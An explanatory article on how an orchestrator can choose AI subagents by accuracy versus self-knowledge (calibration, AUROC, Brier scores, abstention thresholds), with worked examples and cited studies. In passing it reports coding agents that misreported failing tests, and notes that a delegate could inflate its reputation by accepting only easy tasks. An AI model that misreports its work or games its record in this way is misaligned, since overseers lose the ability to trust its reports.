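# Choosing AI delegates by how well they know their own limits

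## Delegation between AI models, and what knowing your limits means

An orchestrator is an AI system that splits a job into parts, gives them to other models and combines their answers. These other models are called delegates, or subagents, and each is a language model with its own instructions and software tools. Delegates differ in skill, price and speed, so the orchestrator or its designer has to decide which delegate gets each part. The obvious rule is to pick the delegate that is right most often. An alternative is to consider whether a delegate can tell its right answers from its wrong ones, because the orchestrator can respond to a wrong answer if the delegate warns that it may be wrong.

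### How an orchestrator hands out work

Orchestration of this kind is ordinary software practice in 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recommends it as the starting design for most uses in its developer guide *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026). In the guide's code review example, the orchestrator sends one subagent to look for security holes in a proposed change, another to check the tests and others to judge style and architecture, and then merges their reports. Teams can be far larger. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a run in which one lead agent divided a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem among 999 helpers.

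An orchestrator and its delegate, or subagent, exchange very little information. According to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, the documentation for the company's agent-building kit, a subagent normally starts with standing instructions and tools but none of the conversation that led to its assignment. The orchestrator has to write a brief containing any file path, error message or earlier decision the subagent needs. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, quotes Anthropic's advice that a brief should state the goal, the form of the answer, the tools and sources to use, and where the task stops. When the subagent finishes, only its last message goes back to the orchestrator, which doesn't see the subagent's searches, failed attempts or doubts unless that message includes them.

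This narrow channel is deliberate. In *The Orchestrator's Tax*, Garg (2026) describes a coding session with four subagents in which a casual status check pulled one subagent's entire transcript into the orchestrator's context. This added tens of thousands of tokens (word fragments) that the orchestrator had to process again at every later step. Garg concludes from that one session that the main use of subagents is to keep such material out of the orchestrator's context. But the orchestrator then gets a conclusion without the working that would show how shaky it is.

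Suppose an orchestrator has to add refunds to an online shop. It sends one delegate to read the existing code and find out how the shop stores prices. A coder will then write the refund function, and a tester will test it. The live system stores prices in cents, but the delegate reads an outdated module and states plainly that the database stores them in euros. The orchestrator copies this statement into the other two briefs. The bank expects cents, so the coder multiplies every stored amount by 100. The tester, also assuming euros, creates an order with a stored amount of 20 and checks that the bank request is for 2,000 cents. All tests pass, but the first customer to return a €20 shirt receives €2,000, because the live system already stores the price as 2,000 cents and the code multiplies it by 100.

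The orchestrator could have opened the files itself, but then it would have been doing the reader's job, and it had no sign that this answer, among dozens, needed checking.

### Where an unnoticed error does its damage

Nothing crashed in the refund case, which is typical of the failures that matter here. In *OrchestraBench*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) call such failures silent. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 work through a chain of sums in which each stage used the previous stage's result, and they planted five kinds of fault, with 30 runs for each. When a tool visibly failed, the model did the sum by hand and every run ended correctly. When the fault was corrupted information already in the context, contradictory results from subagents, or a step taken too early, no run recovered, and the error reached every later stage. Retrying reproduced the error. In pipelines of three to seven stages,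 one hidden early error spoiled between 0.9 and 4.7 later stages on average. The researchers acknowledge that part of that growth comes from the design, because a wrong input in a strict chain of sums can only travel forward.

Real workflows offer more chances to stop an error. An agent that receives a wrong intermediate result may reject it, revise it or adopt it (*From Local Errors to System Failures*, 2026). *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The fault entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. The systems are older ones, and a Claude model did the annotation. The sample also leaves out every run in which an agent caught the mistake in time, so we can't use the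 figures to estimate how often errors go uncaught. But they do suggest that for agents to act on evidence in the record, something has to direct their attention to it.

Bad delegates cause only some of the failures in multi-agent systems. In the three systems that *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) examined, agents doing the concrete work caused about half of the failures, and orchestrators and planners caused 18 to 29%. Systems also lose some correct answers because they can't tell which agent to believe. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier result on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, in which at least one agent had the right answer in 95.5% of cases but the orchestrated answer was right in only 87.4%.

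### What delegation involves beyond picking a model

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a design proposal from Google DeepMind, treats the choice of delegate as one step in a longer sequence. A delegator also transfers authority, assigns responsibility and accountability, sets roles and boundaries, makes its intent clear and establishes grounds for trust. In the refund case, authority covers whether the coder may touch the live payment system, and the proposal would give the coder only the permissions its part requires. A boundary would have restricted the reader to live modules. Accountability determines which delegate's record is marked down when €2,000 leaves the account.

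How much the choice of delegate matters depends heavily on the task. One factor is verifiability, or how hard it is to check the result. Martin's 999 helpers wrote their proofs in Lean, where a computer checks every step, so the team had little need for the helpers' opinions of their own work. The sentence about euros had no such check. Reversibility also matters, because an orchestrator can discard a bad draft but can't recall a payment. Tomašev and colleagues want failures in irreversible, critical tasks to trigger an immediate stop or a call to a human.

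Their remedy for unverifiable work is "contract-first decomposition": delegate a part only if its outcome can be precisely verified, and otherwise keep splitting it until it can. If that were possible everywhere, a delegate's self-knowledge would hardly matter. The refund tests show why it is harder than it sounds, since a test reflects its writer's assumptions. According to the proposal, open-ended research will still need either highly trusted delegates or expensive oversight.

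For that remaining work, the proposal relies on trust calibration, its term for matching the trust placed in a delegate to the delegate's true capability. It separates reputation, a public history of past performance, from trust, the private threshold that a delegator sets for a particular task. But a delegate can inflate its reputation by accepting only easy tasks. It may also be reluctant to challenge or refuse a request because training has left it inclined to please and follow instructions, much as junior aircrew hesitate to contradict a captain. An orchestrator therefore can't take a lack of objection to mean that the delegate is sure.

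### Accuracy, calibration and discrimination

Suppose two delegates answer the same ten questions about the shop's code, and each gets eight right. Accuracy is the share of tasks a delegate gets right when it answers all of them, so each has an accuracy of 80%. Each delegate also gives a confidence for every answer, which is its estimate of the chance that the answer is right.

Delegate A reports 80% confidence in every answer, and exactly 80% of its answers are right. It is perfectly calibrated, because calibration means that stated confidence matches success rate. But its reports don't help the orchestrator tell which two answers are wrong.

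Delegate B reports 95% confidence in its eight right answers and 90% in its two wrong ones. Its calibration is bad, since none of the answers given at 90% is right. But its discrimination is perfect, because every right answer has a higher confidence than every wrong one. In their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) call discrimination "metacognitive sensitivity", a term from psychology. Calibration and discrimination together make up a delegate's self-knowledge.

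The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Eight right and two wrong answers make 16 pairs. Delegate B ranks all 16 correctly and scores 1. Delegate A ties all 16, and each tie counts as half, so it scores 0.5, the same as guessing. For calibration, researchers mostly report the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort answers into bands of confidence, find the gap between average confidence and success rate in each band, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each band. Delegate A scores 0. Delegate B scores 0.22 if 90% and 95% fall into separate bands and 0.14 if they share one, so ECE depends partly on the choice of bands.

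An orchestrator can correct Delegate B's confidence scores from outside the model. Once its track record shows that B's answers at 95% have always been right and its answers at 90% always wrong, it can read "95%" as 100% and "90%" as 0%. This doesn't work for Delegate A, which reports 80% on all ten answers, because any replacement number would also be the same for all ten. The orchestrator could sort A's answers using other information, such as the type of question or a second model's opinion, but A's confidence would contribute nothing. Kim and Kang (2026) make the general point in *Same Answer, Different Confidence* that AUROC depends only on how the answers rank by confidence, and stretching or shifting the scale doesn't change that ranking.

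Both faults occur together in real agents. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had a model write patches for 100 demanding software repairs, and had a second instance of the same model review each patch and estimate the chance that it worked. With GPT-5.2 Codex, a model from late 2025, the average estimate was 73% and the true success rate was 35%. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from stated confidence to observed success, cut the ECE from 0.42 to 0.01. The AUROC was 0.58, with an uncertainty range of 0.46 to 0.70, and Platt scaling doesn't change it because a rising curve keeps the estimates in the same order. After scaling, the reviewer is close to Delegate A, except that its estimates are roughly 35% instead of 80%.

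The repair also requires that the orchestrator know how earlier tasks turned out and that new tasks resemble the old ones. Outcomes are hard to learn for work that the orchestrator can't check.

A delegate may also abstain when it is unsure, either by declining to answer or by handing the task back. Coverage is the share of tasks it answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those tasks. If Delegate B hands back the two tasks on which it was 90% confident, its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is zero. Those two tasks go to a fallback, which may be another model, a person or the orchestrator. Delegate A has no basis for choosing which tasks to hand back, so its expected error rate stays at 20% however many it returns. Calibration matters when the orchestrator sets a confidence cut-off without a track record. A rule to accept anything above 85% would let through both of Delegate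 B's wrong answers and send back all ten of Delegate A's.

### What goes into a Brier score

The Brier score puts these properties into one figure. For each task, take the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), square it, and average over the tasks. Lower is better. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a delegate gets its best expected score by reporting its true probability. If the true chance of success is *p* and the delegate reports *q*, the expected score is

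*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*),

which is smallest when *q* = *p*. A delegate with a true chance of 70% expects a score of 0.21 if it reports 70%, and 0.25 if it reports 90%.

The same identity lets us take the score apart. Put all answers with the same stated confidence *f*ₖ into one group, let *n*ₖ be the number of answers in the group out of *N* in total, and let *o*ₖ be the group's success rate. Within a group the average squared gap is (*f*ₖ − *o*ₖ)² + *o*ₖ(1 − *o*ₖ). Now average over the groups and write *ō* for overall accuracy. The variation of outcomes inside the groups equals the total variation minus the variation between groups, which gives

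Brier score = Σ(*n*ₖ/*N*)(*f*ₖ − *o*ₖ)² − Σ(*n*ₖ/*N*)(*o*ₖ − *ō*)² + *ō*(1 − *ō*).

The first sum is calibration error. The second is resolution, the extent to which success rates differ between confidence levels, and it lowers the score. The last term is base-rate uncertainty, which depends on accuracy alone. For the two delegates:

| | Delegate A | Delegate B | Delegate B, relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
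| Confidence when right / wrong | 80% / 80% | 95% / 90% | 100% / 0% |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.164 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| Base-rate uncertainty | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| Brier score | 0.160 | 0.164 | 0 |

Delegate A has a slightly better raw Brier score, although its confidence is useless for sorting tasks and relabelling Delegate B's confidence levels would make them perfect. *A Calibrated Reflection Approach for Enhancing Confidence Estimation in LLMs* (2026) classifies the Brier score and ECE as measures of calibration and AUROC as a measure of discrimination. This is common, but the Brier score's resolution term means that it partly measures discrimination too. The score also depends on accuracy. A delegate that is right on 95% of tasks and always reports 95% confidence scores 0.0475 with no discrimination. So when two delegates differ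 in accuracy, the one with the better Brier score doesn't necessarily know its limits better.

### Getting a confidence figure out of a delegate

An orchestrator can ask a model how confident it is before, during or after a task. An estimate beforehand helps the orchestrator assign the task, one midway helps it decide whether to stop or reassign the task, and one at the end helps it decide whether to accept the result.

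Kaddour and colleagues measured all three. Estimates made from reading the code, before any work, separated success from failure slightly better than reviews of the finished patch. AUROC was 0.62 against 0.58 for GPT-5.2 Codex, 0.64 against 0.55 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.53 against 0.51 for Gemini 3 Pro. None of these differences is statistically reliable, but the direction is odd, since the reviewer has seen more. The paper's explanation is that a plausible-looking patch reassures the reviewer. In one case, the model estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand and named the correct risk, but gave 82% after seeing the patch, which failed. Claude's confidence also fell during the work, by 46 points in runs that succeeded and 38 points in runs that failed, so an orchestrator that stopped work when confidence fell would have cut off runs that were going to succeed.

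*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) collects 27 methods for estimating a model's confidence and sorts them into three families: numbers the model states, token probabilities, and agreement across repeated samples. Probes on the model's internals are a fourth family.

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it for a number. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) shows the model a question with the model's own answer and asks for a confidence figure from 0 to 100. This works with any delegate that can read a prompt, but the figures tend to be too high. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), GPT-5.1's confidence exceeded its success rate on all five agent benchmarks, with an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.24 and 0.66. Asking may also reduce performance. In the same paper, average task success fell from 28.6% to 27.0%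 as agents were given more elaborate uncertainty reporting.

A language model's output layer assigns a probability to each token it writes, and the average over an answer's tokens can serve as a confidence score. A variant called P(True) uses the probability the model assigns to "True" when asked whether its answer is true. These scores depend on how they are measured. Kim and Kang held the answers of five open models fixed and changed only the text before them. The token score had an average AUROC of 0.57 when the answer followed a bare question and 0.76 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it. The models' stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.70 in both cases, so either method could look better depending on the prompt. On a long job, the probability of the words in the final report also may not reflect the hundred steps behind it.

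Agreement across samples, or self-consistency, means running the task several times and counting how often the runs give the same answer. If seven runs out of ten answer "euros", the confidence is 70%. In tests on the model Qwen3-32B, *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) reports that its sampling methods used four to seven times as much compute as the baseline. The same paper describes a method that used less compute and did about as well as repeatedly asking the model to state a number. This method reads the probabilities of the digits the model might have written and computes the expected number. Agreement also can't expose a mistake that every run makes. If every run finds the outdated module first, all ten will wrongly answer "euros".

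A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, to predict whether the answer is right. A probe doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence, but it does require access to the model's internals and a set of tasks with known outcomes. An orchestrator that uses its delegates through a commercial interface often has no access to their internals or token probabilities, so it must rely on their stated confidence and on repeated runs.

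### Three rules for choosing

One view is that the orchestrator should choose the delegate that is right most often, because that leaves fewer errors to detect. Another is that it should prefer the delegate whose confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, because it can then send the doubtful answers to a fallback and build only on the rest. A third view is that a router should make this judgement instead of the delegates. The router is a separate rule or model that learns from track records where each delegate fails, an approach with roots in older research on learning to defer.

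## The case for choosing the most accurate delegate

When every part of a job needs an answer and the orchestrator has no fallback, the most accurate delegate gets the most work right. Suppose an orchestrator has 100 questions about the shop's code and a choice of two delegates. One gets 90 right but doesn't indicate which 10 are wrong. The other gets 80 right and flags all 20 of its errors. The flags help only if the orchestrator can do something about those 20 questions. If it has no better model to ask, no person on call and no time for another attempt, it must use the flagged answers anyway or leave 20 gaps. Either way, it gets only 80 correct answers, compared with 90 from the first delegate.

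Fallbacks can also help less than expected, because models tend to fail on the same tasks. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, compared two small open models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B, and found a correlation of 0.80 between their success rates on individual maths problems. Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, gave four larger models five attempts each at 50 software repairs. Every model failed all five attempts on eight of the repairs, so passing one of those eight to another of the four models would not have helped.

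The argument is weaker when a missing answer does less harm than a wrong one. If the orchestrator in the refund case had received a warning that the answer about euros was doubtful, it could have delayed the refund button, which would have been better than refunding €2,000 for a €20 shirt.

### Tests instead of self-reports

The second argument is that an outside check finds errors better than the delegate does. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) states that "Execution decides whether work moves." It argues that a delegate judges its work by the same process that produced it, so one misreading of the task can spoil both the work and the judgment.

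In Mehta's experiment, GPT-5 submitted a patch on all 250 of its runs, but only 44% of the patches passed the project's tests. On 19 of the 50 tasks, all five of its patches failed. The five patches for each of these tasks were far more alike than patches for different tasks, which suggests that the model had misread the bug in the same way each time. An orchestrator that looked for agreement between runs would have gained confidence in the failed patches. Asking GPT-5 to explain the bug before editing raised the success rate only to 46%.

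Tests also let the orchestrator keep asking for new patches until one passes or it reaches a limit. We can estimate the cost of this from Mehta's results for GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, both 2025 models, if we assume that every attempt costs the model's average.

| Model and limit | Success if attempts were independent | Measured success | Approximate cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, one attempt | 44% | 44% | $0.62 |
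| GPT-5, up to three | 82% | 58% | $1.30 |
| GPT-5, up to five | 94% | 62% | $1.80 |
| Claude, one attempt | 65% | 65% | $3.26 |
| Claude, up to three | 96% | 74% | $5.40 |

The second column assumes that attempts are independent, so three GPT-5 attempts would all fail with probability 0.56³, or 18%. In fact, 42% of the tasks were unsolved after three attempts, because GPT-5 will probably fail again on a task it has failed once. The costs are lower than the limits suggest because the orchestrator stops at the first success, so with a limit of three, GPT-5 makes about two attempts on average.

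Five attempts by the cheaper model solve slightly fewer tasks than one attempt by the more accurate model, though for a little over half the money. To reach 74%, the orchestrator has to start with the more accurate model. It needs no confidence estimates for either approach. The patch reviews that Kaddour and colleagues ran cost $0.23 each and were little better than guessing at separating good patches from bad ones.

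The table treats the tests as infallible, and real tests pass some wrong patches. Iyengar gives a formula for this case. Let *a* be the chance that an attempt is right and passes, and *s* the chance that it passes at all. Something passes within *N* attempts with probability 1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ, and a fraction *a*/*s* of what passes is right, so for independent attempts at one task

success = (*a*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ).

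Tests that pass some wrong patches are a further reason to want an accurate delegate. Suppose the tests pass 95% of right patches and 20% of wrong ones. For a delegate that is right 44% of the time, *a* is 0.418 and *s* is 0.53, so success can't exceed 79% however often the orchestrator retries. For a delegate that is right 65% of the time, the ceiling is 90%. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) concluded in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that no number of retries lets a weak model match the first attempt of a sufficiently strong one. In this example, the 44% delegate can't match a delegate that is right 85% of the time on its first attempt.

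It also matters who wrote the tests. *FeatureArc* (2026) is a benchmark in which coding agents add features to a program in stages. When an agent's own last test passed, the stage passed the benchmark's hidden tests only 52.7% of the time. In a comparison within the same tasks and stages, the pass rate was 52.9% after a passing self-test and 47.9% after a failing one, so an orchestrator could learn very little from the agents' tests. Agents also sometimes ignore failures in their own test output. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) examined 300 failed coding requests. In at least 43 of them, the agent's test output named a test that later failed in grading, and the agent's last mention of that test still reported a failure. An orchestrator therefore does better to run the tests itself than to accept a delegate's report that they passed.

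Much delegated work has no easy test. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) points out that even unit tests are less comprehensive than proof checkers, and a claim about how a shop stores its prices, or a summary of 30 documents, may have neither. The orchestrator can have another delegate repeat the work or decide how far to trust the answer, and the argument from tests doesn't help with that decision.

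### Repairing a strong model's confidence

An orchestrator can correct a model's overconfidence from outside, but it can't correct a lack of skill that way. On this view, bad calibration is a poor reason to reject a strong delegate.

In *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing*, Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied groups of agents running gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on 4,181 olympiad-style maths problems. The agents' average confidence was 79%, but only 52% of their answers were right. The researchers then used isotonic regression to fit a rising step function from stated confidence to observed success, and tested it on held-out problems. The Brier score improved from 0.302 to 0.208, and the expected calibration error fell from 0.278 to 0.008. An orchestrator that had rejected this model for overconfidence would have given up the model's mathematical skill because of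 a fault that a small lookup table can largely correct.

The AUROC, however, was 0.721 before the repair and 0.720 after it. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a problem that recalibration doesn't fix. A model is right 80% of the time, and all its errors come from confusing minutes with hours. If it reports 90% confidence on every answer, its Brier score is 0.17. Changing every 90% to 80% lowers the score to 0.16. Like Delegate A, the model is then perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones. Yet anyone who could recognise the time-conversion questions would predict every error. The euros-and-cents mistake could be an error of this kind.

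So the argument works for gpt-oss-120b on maths, where confidence already ranked answers fairly well and only the confidence values were wrong. It fails for Gemma-4-31B, an open Google model that Jiang and colleagues also tested. The AUROC of its confidence was 0.54 on one benchmark and 0.44 on the other, and choosing the most confident agent did 5.6 and 11.2 points worse than choosing a valid answer at random. Recalibration wouldn't have helped. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) notes that, for tool use, recalibration changes the cut-off but not which confidence score is better.

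The evidence supports a narrower version of the accuracy view, which is that an orchestrator shouldn't reject a strong model solely because of its calibration error. Weak discrimination between its correct and incorrect answers may still be a reason to reject it.

### How much accuracy a better choice can add

In *Switchcraft* (May 2026), Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft, tested whether orchestrators could gain a lot by matching each task to the right model instead of always using the strongest one. They trained a small language model as a router for tool use, where an agent calls outside software and a single wrong argument can ruin the result. The router reads the request and the list of tools, estimates the chance that each of eight models will make the right call, and picks the cheapest model whose chance is at least 50%.

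The router's choices were right on 82.9% of 12,282 test requests, compared with 82.3% for GPT-5.3-chat, the best single model. The router cost 84% less, at about $0.68 per thousand requests against $4.31. An oracle, a hypothetical router that always picks a model that will succeed if there is one, reached 89.4%.

Choosing perfectly would therefore have added 7.1 points to the best model's accuracy, and the trained router added 0.65, about a tenth of that. The researchers report that the router closed 37% of the gap, but they measure the gap from the accuracy of the cheapest model, GPT-5-nano. The router's 82.9% accuracy comes from the best of 20 training runs, which averaged 81.9%, and the researchers acknowledge that the difference between the router and GPT-5.3-chat is within the variation between runs. The experiment is strong evidence that routing saves money, but it provides almost no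 evidence that routing improves accuracy.

Results in a later version from 2026, with a harder mix of requests, are more favourable to routing. Agarwal and colleagues report 78.3% for the router, 75.6% for the best single model and 85.7% for the oracle, so the router recovered about a quarter of the possible gain, at 59% lower cost. Every model succeeded on 26.9% of the requests and none did on 14.3%, so the choice of model mattered on the remaining 58.8%. Recalibrating the router, by fitting a separate correction to its estimates for each model and tuning the cut-off, raised accuracy from 73.3% to 77.9%, at 2.2 times the cost. Such corrections can't reorder the estimates for one model, but they make estimates for different models comparable.

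A fixed table that assigns each type of task to one model may capture much of the gain from choosing a model for each question. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, Lee (2026) ran 14 models on 294 questions of seven types. The best single model got 245 right on both of two runs, and for 29 of the rest, at least one other model was right. Assigning one model to each type recovered 21 of those 29. Lee adopted a table that also accounts for the question's language, and it got 262 right at less than half the cost of the best single model. Lee chose the assignments using the same 294 questions, so the gain on new ones would probably be smaller. Still, the result suggests amending the accuracy view to choose the delegate that is most accurate on the type of task at hand.

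Most of the potential accuracy gain from choosing a model for each question remains after correcting for lucky answers. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) estimates that, with this correction, an oracle that always picked the best model for the question would make 54% fewer errors than the best single model. But in *The Routing Plateau*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 21 routing methods on five benchmarks, and the best still fell 10 to 30 points short of the oracle. Defaulting to the strongest model therefore gives up accuracy that existing routers also mostly fail to gain.

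### What each handoff costs

Every handoff needs a brief, and the delegate has to learn about the task before it can start. In Garg's coding session, two of the four subagents worked on the same part of the program, and each had to learn its architecture and testing conventions separately. When a delegate hands a task back, the orchestrator has to repeat this preparation with the fallback. A more accurate delegate that can take a larger part and finish it avoids some of this preparation.

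GitHub measured the effect of delegating less in Copilot CLI, its command-line coding assistant. *How we made GitHub Copilot CLI more selective about delegation* (2026) describes sessions in which the main agent responded to a simple request by starting a helper, then waited while the helper searched the code again for information the main agent already had. Helpers also followed outdated file paths. GitHub changed the main agent's guidance so that it would find, edit and check files itself when the work was narrow, and delegate broad searches or work that could run in parallel.

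In GitHub's test on live users, tool failures per session fell by 23%, with search failures down 27% and edit failures down 18%. Waiting time fell by 5% at the 95th percentile, which marks off the slowest twentieth of sessions, and by 3% at the 75th. GitHub found no loss of quality and has since applied the change to all users. It gives no session counts or margins of error and doesn't name its quality measures. The test also varied how often the main agent delegated and did not address which delegate it should prefer.

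Switching models mid-conversation can cost less than staying with one. Providers discount text that a model has recently processed, and an orchestrator loses that discount when it switches. Agarwal and colleagues included this loss in their costs and compared choosing a model afresh at every turn with keeping the current model for as long as the router predicted it would succeed. Keeping the current model cost 7.3% more, with similar accuracy.

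The case for a handoff also depends on how its cost compares with the cost of an error. At the $0.23 per review that Kaddour and colleagues paid, sending 40 answers in the refund job to a second delegate would have cost about $9, while the first returned shirt cost the shop €1,980 more than it should have.

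## The case for choosing the delegate that knows its limits

An orchestrator with a fallback has to decide which tasks to use it for. A delegate that can tell its doubtful answers from its sound ones helps with that decision, and the case for choosing such a delegate depends on how much its warnings save. The relevant theory is selective prediction, which studies systems that may decline to answer. Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, traces it to C. K. Chow, who analysed the trade-off between errors and refusals in papers published in 1957 and 1970.

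### When an answer is worth the risk

Suppose a wrong answer costs *e*, handing a task back costs *h*, and a right answer costs nothing. If the delegate's chance of being right is *p*, answering has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*e*. Handing the task back costs *h* whatever *p* is. The delegate should therefore answer when (1 − *p*)*e* ≤ *h*, which we can rearrange as

*p* ≥ 1 − *h*/*e*.

Under Chow's rule, if an error does five times as much harm as handing the task back, the delegate should answer only when it is at least 80% likely to be right. If an error does 100 times as much harm, the threshold is 99%. If an error does no more harm than handing the task back, the threshold is zero or lower, so the delegate should always answer. An orchestrator with no fallback is in this position if a missing answer does as much harm as a wrong one.

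The cost *h* includes the fallback's fee, the delay and the fallback's own mistakes. If the fallback charges *c* and is wrong with probability *q*, then *h* = *c* + *qe*, and the rule becomes *p* ≥ (1 − *q*) − *c*/*e*. The delegate should answer unless the fallback is more likely to be right by enough to justify its fee. If the fallback tends to fail on the same tasks as the delegate, *q* is high on the tasks it receives, so its average accuracy overstates its value.

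### Two delegates at different prices of error

Suppose Delegate A is now more skilled than Delegate B, but only B's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. On 100 tasks, A gets 85 right and flags nothing. B gets 78 right and flags 25 answers as doubtful, 18 of which are wrong. If the orchestrator hands back the flagged tasks, B returns 71 right answers and 4 wrong ones.

If *h* is 1, A costs 15*e* and B costs 4*e* + 25. The table compares these costs with those of ignoring B's flags and of sending all 100 tasks straight to the fallback.

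| Cost of an error | Delegate A | Delegate B, using its flags | Delegate B, ignoring its flags | Fallback for everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 29 | 22 | 100 |
| 2.3 | 34.5 | 34.2 | 50.6 | 100 |
| 5 | 75 | 45 | 110 | 100 |
| 20 | 300 | 105 | 440 | 100 |

A and B break even at an error cost (*e*) of about 2.3, where 15*e* = 4*e* + 25. Above that, A's eleven extra unflagged mistakes outweigh B's seven extra mistakes.

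B also stops being the best choice when errors are serious enough. Its unflagged answers are right 95% of the time, but once an error is about 19 times as bad as handing a task back, Chow's rule requires more than 95%. The orchestrator should then bypass both delegates, provided the fallback is reliable enough for *h* to stay at 1. B's flagged answers are still right 28% of the time, so acting on its flags is worthwhile only once an error is about 1.4 times as bad as handing a task back.

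*White Elephants and Cash Cows* (Zellinger, 2026) reports something similar for real models. The experiments used cascades, in which one model answers first and passes the questions it is unsure about to a stronger one. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, was mediocre on its own but worked best as the first model because it was better at checking its own answers. But once a mistake cost more than $0.10 and delay cost little, sending every question straight to the stronger model, Qwen3 235B, worked better. Self-knowledge was most valuable when errors cost enough to matter but not enough to justify using the strongest model every time.

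### Why silent errors cost more in a chain

A wrong answer in the middle of a job also spoils the later work that relies on it. In the chains of sums that Chen and colleagues tested, one hidden early error spoiled between 0.9 and 4.7 later stages on average. If each spoiled stage does as much harm as the original mistake, an error that would do 1 unit of harm by itself does between 1.9 and 5.7 units in the chain. The low end of that range is below the break-even point between A and B and the high end is well above it, so a task's position in a pipeline can change which delegate is the better choice.

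A flag prevents this problem only if the orchestrator resolves it before another agent uses the answer. In the refund case, that meant opening one live module before sending out the other two briefs.

Suppose a job has five stages, all of which must be right, and the stages succeed or fail independently. With Delegate A at every stage, 44% of jobs come out right (0.85⁵), and the rest come out wrong without warning. With Delegate B and a perfect fallback, 82% come out right (0.96⁵). If the fallback gets 80% of the flagged tasks right, 62% of jobs come out right. If it gets only 56% of them right, B with its fallback is exactly as accurate as A.

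If nobody takes the flagged tasks, 76% of B's jobs stop partway, 18% finish correctly and 6% finish with an unnoticed error. B would then suit an orchestrator that moves money, but not one that has to deliver something every time.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in which someone acted on a silent error. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, so he bought a full-price ticket to a family funeral. The airline's policy didn't allow this, and a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay damages. The chatbot had given no sign of doubt and had no way to refer policy questions elsewhere. However, the paper leaves open when agents in a chain amplify each other's errors and when they dampen them. The arithmetic above assumes that no later stage catches errors,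 so it probably overstates the advantage of flags in systems where agents check each other's work.

### Guaranteeing an error rate

Chow's rule requires someone to put a number on how bad an error is, which can be hard. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) describes a method that lets the user set an acceptable error rate instead, then looks for the largest share of tasks the system can answer without exceeding that rate. The paper gives the example of a self-driving system that must decide when to hand control to the driver.

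A risk-coverage curve shows this trade-off. It plots the error rate on accepted tasks (selective risk) against the share of tasks accepted (coverage), as the orchestrator accepts tasks in order from most to least confident. At full coverage, selective risk equals the delegate's overall error rate. Delegate A's curve is flat at 15% on average, because any group of its answers is as good as any other. Delegate B's stays at 5.3% until 75% coverage, then climbs to 22% as the orchestrator starts accepting flagged answers. The curves cross at about 88% coverage, so A makes fewer errors only if the orchestrator needs nearly every task answered.

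The curve can change a great deal even when the answers don't. Geifman and El-Yaniv ranked one image-recognition network's answers first by the highest score the network gave any label, then by how much its output varied when they switched off parts of the network at random. On the top-ranked 60% of ImageNet images, the error rate was 10% with the first ranking and over 20% with the second.

Their algorithm for choosing a threshold needs a sample of *m* past tasks with known outcomes. It tries a threshold near the middle of the confidence ranking and counts the errors among the tasks above it. It then allows for luck by calculating an upper bound on the true error rate. If *k* of the *n* accepted tasks were wrong, the bound is the value of *b* that solves

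Σ (*n* choose *j*) *b*ʲ(1 − *b*)ⁿ⁻ʲ = *δ*′, summing over *j* from 0 to *k*.

The left side is the chance of seeing *k* or fewer errors if the true rate were *b*. So if the true rate were above the bound, the chance of a result this good would be less than *δ*′. If the bound is below the target, the algorithm lowers the threshold to accept more tasks. Otherwise, it raises the threshold. Each step halves the remaining range, so the search takes about log₂ *m* steps. At any step, a lucky sample could make the bound too low, so the algorithm divides the total permitted risk of failure, *δ*, equally among the steps. The chance that any of the bounds is wrong is then less than *δ*.

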